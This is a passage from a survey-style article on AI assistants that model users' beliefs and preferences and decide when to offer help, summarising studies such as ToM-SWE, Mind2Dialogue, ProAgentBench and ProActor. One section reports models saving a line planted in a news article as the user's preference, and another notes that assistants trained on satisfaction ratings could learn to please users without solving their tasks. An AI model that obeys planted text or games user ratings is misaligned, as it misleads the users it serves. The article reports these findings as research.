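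The test itself has 390 artificial cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. In each, a language model invented a user with a mistaken belief and a request that follows from it. The tested models see what the user saw and asked for, but not what the user believes. In the separate version, they infer the user's belief, infer the user's background and propose a solution in three unconnected calls. In the combined version, they do all three in one call and have to use the first two answers in the third. Averaged over the four subjects, the solutions scored as follows, out of 100:

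| Model | Separate | Combined | Combined, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

More reasoning in general doesn't explain the gain from combining the steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0 when Ruan and colleagues told it only to reason step by step, compared with 37.5 when it considered the user's mind. Giving models the user's actual belief and background generally improved their solutions. When the researchers supplied descriptions from other cases instead, average scores fell for every model they evaluated, so a wrong user model can be worse than none.

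However, every case in the test contains a mistaken belief, so telling a model to think about what the user believes also gives it a hint about where to look. The test would not penalize a model that distrusted every user, but such a model would waste a lot of real programmers' time, since about half of their instructions were fine. The earlier conversation may also reveal the technical fault as well as the user's state of mind. Given ten turns of that conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.4 for solutions but only 41.8 for its description of the user's background.

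Still, the models use additional evidence, which language models have not always done. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* tested Google's Gemma 2 models, from 2024, on recommending flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer. Their performance stayed the same however much information they received.

### When an event changes a preference

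Suppose Karim told his assistant in spring that he likes client calls in the evening. In autumn he says that he now picks up his daughter at five. He doesn't mention calls, but a colleague would stop suggesting evenings.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper, describes a test of nine models on 27,720 items about changes in a user's preferences. When users stated a change outright, the models almost always followed it. When an event only implied the change, they were right in 2.2 to 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for people. This is worse than guessing, so the models must have tended to choose the old preference.

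Some of the models worked out in writing what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely to act on it. *SimpleToM* found the same gap in a task much further from an assistant's work. According to Barlark, accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, so the lowest figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use. But in the conversational version, the models began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

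Models can miss a change in a user's preference even when the user states it. In the dialogues of *When Context Changes* (2026), a user replaces an earlier preference with a new one, and the model has to give the current one. Accuracy fell from 47.1% with one outdated preference in the conversation to 31.7% with six. Much of the difficulty came from a later remark, included in half of the dialogues, that the user is still thinking about the old option. With one outdated preference, the model answered correctly in 88 of 120 dialogues without this remark and in 25 of 120 with it. Some of these errors are forgivable because the remark can be ambiguous. If Karim moves his calls to the morning and then says he is still thinking about evenings, a human assistant might wonder whether he has changed his mind back.

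The human assistant would probably ask Karim. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lets a language model do the same by treating a preference as established, uncertain or revised. The assistant can act on the preference, ask for missing information, confirm what it believes, hedge, or recalibrate. This applies Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and doing nothing to what the assistant remembers. After hearing about the daughter, it could ask Karim once whether evening calls still suit him, instead of silently keeping or dropping them.

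### An agent that keeps notes on the programmer

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a written user model in detail on programming work. It paired a coding agent, which edits files and runs programs, with a second agent that only studies the user. For example, if a programmer asks for a program that collects data from web pages, the coding agent can choose between several libraries, but the programmer's favourite may appear only in a conversation from last month.

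The second agent keeps a memory with three tiers:

- complete records of past sessions;
- an analysis of each session, covering what the user wanted, how they communicated and what coding preferences they showed;
- an overall profile, which groups recurring preferences and summarises the user's coding and communication style.

During a session, the coding agent decides when to consult the second agent and sends it a question along with the session so far. The second agent sees the overall profile and can search or open files from the other two tiers, taking at most three such steps by default. It then returns suggestions, such as keeping changes small, which the coding agent reads before its next action.

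When a session ends, the coding agent requests an update to the user's profile. The system saves the full session record, and a second agent writes an analysis that covers the user's intentions and emotional state, then revises the profile. Zhou and colleagues separate the two agents so that the coding agent can focus on the code without having to process a long history of the user.

To test the design, the researchers derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions whose users had consented to research. Each profile combined a way of communicating with a set of coding preferences. The researchers gave each profile 20 past sessions from one developer, which GPT-5 adjusted to fit the profile, for instance by shortening messages if the profile specified brief exchanges. They then paired the profiles with 500 problems from a programming benchmark, replaced the exact problem descriptions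 with vague requests, and had GPT-5 play the user. A simulated user who dislikes long exchanges answers only one question, and may refuse to answer if the agent asks too many at once. A task counts as solved if the finished code passes the benchmark's tests.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the pair of agents solved 59.7% of the tasks, and the coding agent alone solved 18.1%. The simulated users also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

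| Coding model | Coding agent alone | With search of past sessions | With user-modelling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.26 | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-480B | 2.48 | 2.54 | 3.24 |

The middle column shows results for a coding agent that could search the same past sessions itself. With all three models, it solved fewer tasks than the pair. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also did worse than the agent without any history, solving 14.4% of tasks compared with 18.7%. In a preliminary run on 100 tasks, Zhou and colleagues also had one agent do both the coding and the user modelling, and it solved about 27%. In this test, access to past sessions was not enough, and the sessions first had to be turned into usable instructions.

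An average session of the coding agent cost $1.08, and the second agent, which modelled the user, added $0.17 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. When it ran on the much smaller GPT-5 nano, it added $0.02 per session, and the two agents still solved 38.0% of a sample of 100 tasks.

### Where the gain came from

The tests check only whether the code works, not whether it uses the libraries the user prefers, so the profile probably helps so much by improving communication. The vague request leaves out details that the simulated user knows, and an agent that knows how this user likes to answer questions can get more of those details.

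Zhou and colleagues also tested the second agent on a benchmark with vague requests but no past sessions or individual profiles, where it raised the share of solved tasks from 51.9% to 63.4%. Memory therefore can't account for all of the improvement, and part of it seems to come from having another model interpret the request, regardless of who made it.

The larger gain also depends on the same profile having shaped the past sessions and controlled the simulated user. Hui and Boutilier's typing assistant had a similar advantage when it recognised user types that came from its own network. Real programmers don't follow a profile and leave a messier record, and simulated users can be unrealistically knowledgeable and compliant.

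The user-modelling agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in all the main experiments, even when the coding agent ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In those cases the pair had the help of a newer model as well as a user model, which complicates the comparison between models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the single agent's 27% to the difficulty of handling so much material at once. Newer models have since replaced all three coding models and may have less difficulty with this.

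Satisfaction and success usually went together, with a correlation of 0.74 for the pair using Claude Sonnet 4. But simulated users were quite often satisfied when the task failed. The rate of unsolved tasks with high satisfaction was 21.5% for the pair and 8.8% for the coding agent alone. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and found that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and had not been misled about the outcome. They count this as an advantage, which it is if the programmer finishes the job with the agent's notes. But an assistant trained on such ratings could learn to please users without solving their tasks.

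### Seventeen developers

Zhou and colleagues then had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks on their own work. In 209 sessions, the user-modelling agent made 174 suggestions. The developers accepted 74.1% unchanged and 12.1% after changes, and rejected about 14%.

The agent did well when a request was somewhat vague but contained enough technical context to connect it with earlier work. It did much worse when the developer gave it almost no information. In a sample of 50 suggestions, the agent typically stated 90 to 95% confidence in the successful ones and often less in the failures, for instance 70%. An assistant could use this difference to decide when to ask a question instead of making a suggestion.

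The study had no control group, so the 86% doesn't measure how much the profile contributed. Many programmers would accept a suggestion to add a test for a new function from an assistant that knew nothing about them, and a user like Ruth would have raised the acceptance rate whatever the agent suggested. The researchers didn't collect the code or the conversations, for privacy reasons, and they don't claim that anyone worked faster.

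One developer said the agent's suggestions helped them write out rules that were already in previous conversations. For that developer, the profile mainly saved repetition, which is useful but needs little insight into anyone's mind. The study does not show whether the agent can choose a good moment to make suggestions, because they came within tasks that the developers had already started. Researchers have used much smaller models than these for timing.

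### From the screen, or from a simulated mind

While ToM-SWE learns only from conversations with the coding agent, general user models, which Shaikh and colleagues presented in 2025, draw on whatever the user does on the computer. From screenshots and similar records, a language model infers propositions about the user in plain words, gives each a confidence level, and revises them as new records arrive. If Karim rewrites the same paragraph of his budget four times and then opens last year's version, the model might infer that he is probably struggling with the forecast. This approach can detect needs that Karim never mentions to an assistant, but the inferences may be wrong, since he may have opened last year's budget to copy the layout.

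Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, try to improve the language model's own ability to make such inferences. The obstacle is a lack of training data. Ordinary conversations rarely show how someone would reply if they knew what the user was privately thinking, because nobody recorded the thoughts. Wang and colleagues therefore simulate both the thoughts and the conversation. At each turn, language models take three steps:

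1. They update the user's mental state, based on the persona, the previous state and the conversation so far.
2. They write the user's next message, based on the persona, the new state and the conversation.
3. They write the assistant's reply, based on all of this and the new message.

The state has a stable part (values and background) and a passing part (mood and current worries). Hui and Boutilier divided their typists' states in a similar way. The assistant that writes the replies is called the "Oracle" because it can read the state.

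Suppose a simulated user, Karim, asks for a shorter reply to a client, and his state records that he is afraid of sounding pushy. The Oracle has access to that state, so it both shortens and softens the reply. Wang and colleagues then train another language model, the student, on the conversation and the Oracle's reply without showing it the state. The student has to learn which hints in Karim's words indicate that the reply should be softer.

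Sometimes there are no such hints. The best the student can do is to match the average of the Oracle's replies over all the states that fit the visible text:

$$\bar q(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[q(y\mid x,s)\bigr],$$

where *x* is what the student sees, *s* is the user's state and *y* is the reply. If the same request comes from worry in 70% of the training conversations and from haste in 30%, a perfect student will soften the reply 70% of the time and merely shorten it 30% of the time. A human assistant in doubt would ask Karim which he wanted. The Oracle has little reason to demonstrate such a question because it already knows the answer, so this kind of training may teach the student to guess where it should ask.

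Wang and colleagues trained three small models on 8,244 examples. Some were conversations with the Oracle and the rest were questions and answers about the simulated users. They then used tests whose content had not been in the training data:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing replies that respect a user's preferences (PrefEval) | 23.4% | 56.8% | +40.9 | +26.6 |
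| Choosing the reply that suits the user (PersonaMem-v2) | 32.0% | 42.0% | +13.6 | +10.2 |
| Who believes what in a story (ToMi) | 80.5% | 82.3% | +7.0 | +2.2 |
| Inferring a belief (BigToM) | 31.0% | 44.0% | +24.8 | −8.2 |
| Predicting an action (BigToM) | 23.5% | 31.0% | +17.8 | −7.0 |

In the two BigToM rows, a story counts as correct only if the model answers correctly both when the character's belief is true and when it is false. OLMo got worse on this measure while improving at respecting preferences, so a model can become a more considerate assistant without getting better at reasoning about beliefs.

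Training Llama on conversations alone raised its score for writing replies that respect users' preferences from 24.5% to 66.0%. Training it only on questions about users instead lowered the score to 22.7%, although it became much better at choosing the right reply from a list. Learning facts about users evidently didn't improve its ability to use them in its own replies.

The method has worked only on small models, and GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on the same preference test without this training, so it is uncertain whether larger models would gain anything. Human checkers approved 98% of 1,240 training conversations as consistent and coherent, but they were judging the writing, and nobody knows whether real people with such worries would behave like the simulated users. Wang and colleagues describe the simulated states as control variables, not measurements of anyone's mind.

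### Hypotheses or a good archive

Gena argues that an assistant should store explicit hypotheses about the user's beliefs, goals and emotions, and keep revising them. These hypotheses should explain the user's behaviour and persist from one encounter to the next, whereas the hidden variables in older systems mostly just improved predictions in a single task. The record would still include Karim's habit of refusing morning proposals, but as evidence for a hypothesis about why he refuses them.

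If the assistant recorded such hypotheses, it could tell Karim why it held back a proposal, and he could correct the reason. Gena proposes judging such a system by its predictions and also by whether its account of the user stays coherent over time, its revisions are plausible, and its explanations help. The paper argues for this approach but doesn't test it in an experiment.

A simpler alternative is to keep what the user has said and done and have a capable language model read it when needed. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a person's past reviews and the descriptions of new items from Amazon or Goodreads, a site for book reviews. Without training for the task, it predicted the person's choices about as well as a conventional recommendation system trained on around a million interactions. *The Value of Personalization in Large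 Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimated how often users would prefer a personalised answer to one from a standard model, the one that is best on average. Users would prefer an answer chosen from several models' answers 65% of the time if the choice used knowledge of the user, and 54% of the time if it used the question alone. Adding the user's preferences to the standard model's prompt did about as well as the personalised choice.

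Neither result required a theory of the user's mind. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' comparison, adding an ordinary memory system to Qwen2.5-7B brought its scores within about two points of the specially trained version's on both PersonaMem tests.

These results are strong evidence that an archive is enough to predict what someone will like, as long as the person stays much the same. They are weaker evidence against Gena than they look, because the reviews that GPT-5 read already contained some of the explanation that Gena wants an assistant to store. A review often gives the reason for a choice, while a click, as Cruz and colleagues point out, records only the choice. When the researchers distilled the text into an explicit profile of each person's stated preferences about thousands of characteristics, the profile predicted choices just as well as the text itself.

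ToM-SWE's user profile did far better than a search of the raw records. This shows the value of condensing the records into a profile, but it doesn't settle the matter for Gena. The profile consists mainly of preferences and habits, with few competing explanations of the user's behaviour, so someone who rejects mental-state hypotheses could accept the result.

*Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Gena's proposal. Its system keeps estimates of the other person's beliefs, desires and intentions. After each turn, it can add, revise or retract an estimate if its confidence in the change is high enough. In simulated social situations graded by GPT-4o, the system modestly raised the overall scores of Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.56 to 3.80, and the newer Gemma4-26B, from 3.67 to 3.82. The system also adapts to the other person's cultural background, so the scores don't show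 how much the revisable memory contributed.

Explicit hypotheses are most likely to be worth the effort when circumstances change. An archive entry containing only "likes client calls in the evening" has no stated link to Karim's daughter. If the entry also includes "because his evenings are free", the assistant has a reason to doubt it as soon as Karim mentions collecting her at five. The assistant still has to act on that doubt, which the models in the study of implied changes often failed to do.

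### Who can read and correct the profile

A profile that contains reasons is also more personal than a list of clicks. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user chats with a model about something harmless, such as tidying a garage, and mentions in passing that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models recorded this in their notes in 78 to 100% of cases. One note included advice to use gentle language and avoid anything that might make tasks feel overwhelming.

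Notes about a user's mental state can make a model leave out information the user needs for a decision, often without any sign that something is missing. For example, an assistant that spares an anxious user the details of a tax form may also leave out the deadline.

The note can also come from someone other than the user. In another experiment from the same paper, models summarised a local news article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's preference every time, GPT-6 Luna saved a preference for brevity in 13% of cases, and Claude Haiku never did. A profile therefore needs to record where each entry came from, so that Karim can distinguish what he said from what the assistant guessed or a stranger inserted.

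Zhou and colleagues recommend that systems like theirs ask for consent, disclose what they store and how they use it, keep as little as possible, restrict access, and let users delete their data. Three tiers of memory make deletion harder. If a programmer deletes the record of a session in which they lost their temper, the conclusion that they are easily irritated may survive in the overall profile. To prevent this, the assistant would have to trace every conclusion to its evidence and reconsider it when that evidence is deleted.

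They also suggest keeping the user model on the user's own device while the coding agent runs in the cloud. This protects the raw history, but the coding agent still receives the suggestions, and one such as "explain this slowly, the user finds it difficult" reveals part of the profile. Local storage also helps little if the model that reads the history runs on a company's servers. A model small enough for a laptop may be less capable. In the cost comparison, the pair solved clearly fewer tasks with the small GPT-5 nano than with Claude Sonnet 4.

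A general user model also raises a privacy problem for other people. Karim can agree to let an assistant record his screen, but the screen shows the client's emails and Ruth's messages, and they haven't agreed. His employer might want the record too. An estimate of when he is busy is harmless if the assistant only uses it to avoid interrupting him, but it could harm him if it went into a report to his employer on how he spends his mornings.

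Karim can read a written profile and object to it, but the student model in Mind2Dialogue doesn't have to write down what it infers about him, so there may be no entry to correct. Even with a written profile, if he deletes "finds forms difficult" but the assistant keeps the conversation that led to it, the next update may bring the sentence back. To prevent this, the assistant has to store his objection too and give it more weight than its own inference.

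## Learning when to offer help, 2024–2026

Even if Karim has read and corrected his profile, his assistant still has to decide whether to offer help at ten o'clock on a Tuesday. This became a practical question in September 2025, when OpenAI released a preview of ChatGPT Pulse, which does research unasked and delivers updates based on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), an assistant that only answers questions always leaves the next step to the user.

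A year later OpenAI launched dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next step. In December 2026 the company began gradually extending them to adult subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Plus plan in supported regions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a lower price for a television its user bought a few weeks ago. It checks the shop's price-match policy, then starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot can work without interrupting its user while they are away, but it does interrupt them when it asks for that approval.

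Most of the controls OpenAI describes concern topics, data and permission. Pulse users can rate updates, delete their past ratings and choose whether ChatGPT may read their Gmail and calendar in the background, which is off by default. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Users can control timing by pausing a dot, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). Pausing is too coarse for someone like Karim, who wants no updates before lunch and client updates after it. He could presumably tell the dot this in plain words, but he would have to know his own rule first.

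The investor M. G. Siegler tested dots and Meta's rival assistant, Muse. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) finds that both strike a good balance, but warns that users will switch off an assistant that is too forward. Siegler also praises Instinct, a start-up's assistant, for messaging users from the start to show them what it can do. This solves the problem of users not knowing what to ask for, but it also means that the assistant makes many of its offers when it knows least about the user.

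### Pauses in programming

Programming is convenient for studying timing because the editor registers every keystroke. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of proactive programming assistants. By its account, Valerie Chen and colleagues found that unprompted suggestions at natural pauses, such as after a finished function, made developers 17% more efficient. Pu and colleagues found that developers considered the same suggestion supportive at a pause but disruptive during active coding. The developers also preferred an assistant that could detect their state to one that followed a fixed schedule.

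Waiting for a pause is therefore a sensible general rule, but a pause is weaker evidence that someone needs help if they often stop to think. The rule is also of little use in the many hours of office work that involve no programming, where there is no finished function to mark a pause. To study that work, researchers needed recordings of ordinary computer use.

### Five hundred hours of screenshots

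*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 hours of such recordings, mostly from students. A program took a screenshot every second, logged the active application and divided the activity into 28,528 events. In 7,222 of these, the participant was using a language model, most often to look something up. Participants reviewed their screenshots and could delete any of them.

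The test has two stages. A model first sees the past five minutes of activity and decides whether the user needs help now. If so, it predicts what kind of help the user wants and what they will ask. The correct answer in the first stage is "yes" if the participant turned to a language model at that point. For the "no" cases, the researchers chose similar-looking moments, so that a model could not score well just by recognising when the computer was idle.

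This method provides thousands of labels without interrupting anyone, but it records only the help that people sought. If Karim would have welcomed a suggestion but didn't think to ask, the method labels that moment as one when he needed no help. Even when he does consult a chatbot, he might not have wanted a pop-up ten seconds earlier.

Without special training or step-by-step reasoning, the models made the first decision as follows:

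| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% |

Precision is the share of offers that came at the right moment, and recall is the share of right moments at which the model offered help. The figures imply that half of the test moments were right for an offer, so a program that always offered help would have had 50% accuracy, 50% precision and 100% recall. Several of the models had scores close to these. All of them are now outdated, and newer models may be more selective.

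Precision would be lower in daily use, because most moments are not right ones. DeepSeek offered help at 81% of the right moments and, by calculation, 52% of the wrong ones. In the recordings, about a quarter of all events involved a language model. If the same rates applied there, DeepSeek would make 20 well-timed offers and 39 badly timed ones per 100 events, a precision of 34%. Its actual precision might be higher, because the researchers deliberately chose wrong moments that were hard to recognise.

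Reasoning step by step before deciding did not reliably help. It raised Llama's recall to 99% but cut Qwen3-VL-8B's to 17%. Tang and colleagues observed that models that reasoned tended to imagine problems the user might have later instead of assessing what the user needed now.

### Why invented users ask at the wrong times

Training on real behaviour helped much more than training on invented examples. The researchers trained Llama on 741 examples from the recordings and, separately, on 741 invented by a language model. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0% with the real examples and to 62.1% with the invented ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 63.5% with the real examples and to 54.8% with the invented ones.

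One difference between real and simulated users lies in the rhythm of their requests. People ask several questions in quick succession and then none for hours. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score,

$$B=\frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu},$$

where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The score is −1 for a perfectly regular rhythm, about 0 if requests come at random, and close to 1 if they come in tight clusters. The participants scored 0.787, which means that the standard deviation was more than eight times the average gap. When a language model decided at the same points in time whether the user would ask for help, the score was only 0.166, and the standard deviation was 1.4 times the average.

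A recent request is good evidence that another will follow soon. An assistant trained on evenly spaced requests would give this evidence too little weight, and would offer help too readily during long gaps between requests.

These trained models learned from several participants at once. To tailor predictions to one person, the researchers gave untrained models a memory of that participant's past. The best version of this memory was a graph linking the applications and windows the person used to the kinds of help they had sought there. It raised average accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%, and the share of correct predictions about the kind of help from 31.2% to 39.6%. Retrieving similar past events without the graph raised accuracy to 55.0%.

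The gain may come partly from habits that most participants shared, such as consulting a chatbot while programming. Giving the models another participant's history would have shown how much of the gain depended on information specific to each user.

### A threshold that moves after every answer

Screenshots show what a person is working on but not how hard they find it. Liu, Karoui and colleagues therefore measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, in 32 people as they answered general-knowledge questions on a computer. The electrodes were on two fingers of the hand not holding the mouse. The program also recorded how often the mouse pointer changed vertical direction, how often it stood still for more than half a second, and how long those pauses lasted.

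Two simple formulas estimated mental load from these signals, one using skin data and the other using mouse data. Both also accounted for whether the question was hard. The program used the higher estimate so that it would detect overload even if only one signal showed it. When that estimate exceeded a threshold, a pop-up offered help. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question, and a language model explained it.

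The program adapted to each person in two ways. Participants first answered 20 questions and rated the mental load of each, and the program adjusted the formulas to match these ratings. Then, after every further question, it moved the threshold, which started at 12:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help offered | +1 | −4 |
| Help offered and accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Help offered and not accepted | +4 | +2 |

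A higher threshold means fewer offers. Someone who declines help three times and answers correctly each time raises the threshold from 12 to 24. A user like Ruth, who accepts every offer, lowers it each time, whether or not the help was useful, so she would soon receive an offer at nearly every question.

Each participant used three versions of the assistant in random order, for 20 questions each. One version followed the table, one reversed every change in it, and one moved the threshold at random.

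| | Rules as designed | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers per 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Moments of need missed | 21% | 43% | 44% |

After each question, participants said whether they had needed help, and the last row compares the assistant's decisions with those reports. Participants also rated the first version as more efficient, more dependable and more concerned with their interests.

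The abstract reports an improvement of 21%, which is the difference between the 62% and the 41% of correct answers in the initial calibration questions. The comparison with random changes is fairer and shows a difference of 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 12. Even this difference may not be due to timing alone. With the rules as designed, people accepted help on almost ten of 20 questions, compared with six or seven in the other versions, so they may have done better because they received more explanations.

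All three versions also started from the same calibrated formulas, so the experiment tests whether it matters which way the threshold moves. It doesn't show whether fitting the formulas to each person was worth the effort, or whether a moving threshold is better than a well-chosen fixed one.

A more basic obstacle to using these rules at work is that they depend on knowing whether the user's answer was right. A quiz program can look this up, but there is no answer key for Karim's reply to the client.

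In interviews afterwards, most participants said they accepted help when they were unsure, but they differed in how unsure they had to be. Some wanted help only when their confidence fell to about 50%, while one accepted it even when completely certain, because they saw no downside to being surer still. A measure of mental load cannot detect that a person like this wants help, since someone who is certain of the answer isn't struggling.

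### A small model that wakes a large one

The assistants in *ProAgentBench* use a language model at every check to decide whether the user needs help. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of computation, because the model has to read the activity history even when the answer is to stay silent. An earlier desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose using a much smaller model for this decision and calling the language model only when there is something to say.

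The model represents the user's activity as a graph. Its nodes are events and the files, applications, web pages and search queries they involve. Each event is linked to the items it involves and to the events just before and after it. If Karim opens his budget at 9:10, 9:40 and 10:05, all three events are linked to the same file. In each of three rounds, the model then updates every node with information from its neighbours, giving some neighbours more weight than others according to what it has learned. The node for the 10:05 event can therefore include information about the two earlier visits.

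The model estimates the probability that the current event calls for help and scores the relevance of each item connected with the event. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model receives the recent history and up to 20 of these items, and writes a suggestion.

In a test of deciding when to offer help, the small graph model had a 0.738 chance of ranking a random event that required help above a random one that did not, where guessing gives 0.5. The best language model trained for the same decision reached 0.668. On a consumer laptop, the graph model took 14 milliseconds per event, while an eight-billion-parameter language model took 1.16 seconds. At 240 checks an hour, that is about three seconds of computing compared with more than four and a half minutes. The graph model needs about 220 megabytes of memory, so the history can stay on the user's machine until there is a suggestion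 to write.

When the graph model chose the timing and listed the relevant items, suggestions from all 14 language models in the test improved, by an average of 16.7 points on the F1 scale from 0 to 100, which combines precision and recall. Timing contributed little of this gain and evidently mattered less in this test than knowing which file the user cares about. When the researchers had the language models write a suggestion at every event but kept the list of relevant items, the score fell by only 3.2 points. It fell by 8.6 when they replaced the list with unrelated items. The scores came from a second model trained to judge suggestions, which may penalize bad timing less than a person would.

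The answer to the title's question is thus only a partial no. The language models tested as triggers had 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger and might choose better moments, but they would cost much more to run. As a compromise, *PRISM* (Fu, 2026) uses a decision rule for when to intervene and applies slow reasoning only in selected cases. It produced 23% fewer false alarms than strong alternatives on a benchmark for proactive assistants.

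The graph model uses one set of weights and one threshold for everyone, so if Ruth and Karim did exactly the same things at their computers, it would interrupt them at the same moments. It could still serve as the shared part of a personal system. The obvious addition is an action threshold for each user, based on how bad a wrong offer is for that person. But this requires accurate probabilities, and in the researchers' calibration test the model's were off by about 33 percentage points on average. A threshold that moves with the user's reactions, as in the quiz, would only need the scores to rank moments in roughly the right order.

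### Rewarding an assistant for being early

An offer of help can be well timed at several points in a conversation. Suppose a customer tells a support agent in the third message that a parcel arrived damaged, and accepts a refund in the eighth. If only the eighth message is labelled as the correct moment in the training data, an assistant that prepares the refund form at the fifth is marked wrong, even though preparing it early was helpful.

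Ding, He and colleagues (*ProActor*, 2026) had a language model read 7,042 customer-support conversations and 968 between mortgage advisers and clients. The model read each conversation through to its end and marked every point at which each action would have been suitable. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model, which produced several alternative proposals at each turn. Training made the better proposals more likely. In the most balanced version, the reward at first depended only on agreement with the marked actions. A second language model's grade for timing was then gradually added, rising to as much as 30% of the reward.

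On the support conversations, this version had a timing score of 0.252, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.164 and 0.227, depending on the prompt. But no moment in the conversation was suitable for 10.9% of the actions it declared ready, compared with 1.7 to 6.5% for the other three. On the mortgage conversations, it scored lower on timing than the best competitors.

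The timing score counts an action as well timed if it comes no later than the last suitable moment, so it doesn't penalise proposals that come far too early. The trained model also marked about half of its proposed actions as ready, more than any of the three competitors did. Part of its better timing may therefore be greater eagerness, which is not an improvement in an assistant that interrupts people. Ding and colleagues found that giving the timing grade more weight made the model improve its timing faster but also pick up false triggers faster. A company could use this weight to choose how readily its assistant offers help, but only for all users at once, because changing it requires retraining the model.

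*ProActor* learns nothing about the individual customer, and the customers in the recorded conversations it learns from cannot react to its offers. Ding and colleagues also warn that if a company's staff offered less help to certain groups of customers, an assistant trained on their conversations may do the same.

### The first weeks with a new user

The methods differ most in what they need from someone they have never met:

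| Method | Learned from many people | Learned about one user | Needed from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in *ProAgentBench* | the language model's general knowledge | where this person has sought help before | a record of past requests; participants recorded for a month |
| Quiz assistant | which signals indicate mental load | strength of the signals, threshold for offers | 20 rated questions, then one reaction at a time |
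| Graph model | which activity calls for help | nothing lasting | nothing |
| *ProActor* | when actions suit a conversation | nothing | nothing |

The last two work on the first day because they treat every user alike. The quiz assistant adapts within minutes because it has only a few numbers to adjust, but the user has to give 20 ratings in a row. People may accept that in a paid experiment but not at work. The session lasted only about an hour, so nobody knows whether the adjusted formulas would still fit the same person the next day. It is also unclear how much of a month's history the assistant needs before the memory in *ProAgentBench* becomes useful.

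Karim's timing preference would take longer to learn than a single threshold because it depends on the hour and the subject. If the assistant distinguishes four parts of the day and five kinds of proposal, it has 20 combinations to learn about. Collecting five reactions to each would take 100 proposals, or five working weeks at four proposals a day, and Karim may have switched the assistant off by then.

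Data from other people can shorten this period, as they did for the office workers in Fogarty's study. How much they help depends on how much weight the assistant gives them. Suppose that other users accept 60% of morning proposals, and that the assistant stops making them when its estimate for Karim falls below half. If it counts the general figure as ten of his own reactions, it starts as though he had accepted six proposals out of ten. After three refusals its estimate is 6/13, or 46%, and it stops. If the general figure counts as 100 reactions, Karim has to refuse 21 proposals before it stops. If it counts as only one, a single refusal on a bad morning is enough.

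The right weight depends on how much people differ. If nearly everyone accepts about 60% of offers, three refusals are probably bad luck, and the assistant should keep trying. Three refusals are strong evidence about Karim if some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing, like the two researchers in Fogarty's offices. To set the weight, a company needs repeated reactions from each of many users, because a pooled average does not show how much individuals differ from it.

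## Tests with simulated users, 2025–2026

A recording of a user can't react to a new assistant, and this matters more the more the new assistant's choices differ from the old one's. Suppose Karim rejected a proposal at ten and emailed the client at eleven. If the assistant had made the proposal at half past ten, he might have accepted it and not sent the email, in which case the client wouldn't have replied. If an assistant chooses between proposing and waiting at ten moments in a morning, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of choices, and the recording covers only one.

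Recordings can show what people do without a proactive assistant, such as when they turn to a chatbot, and *ProAgentBench* used them this way. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KnowU-Bench* that a fixed log can't test whether an assistant asks for a missing preference, seeks consent, or stops after a refusal. Those tests need a user who responds, so researchers have built programs that simulate one.

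### A simulated phone

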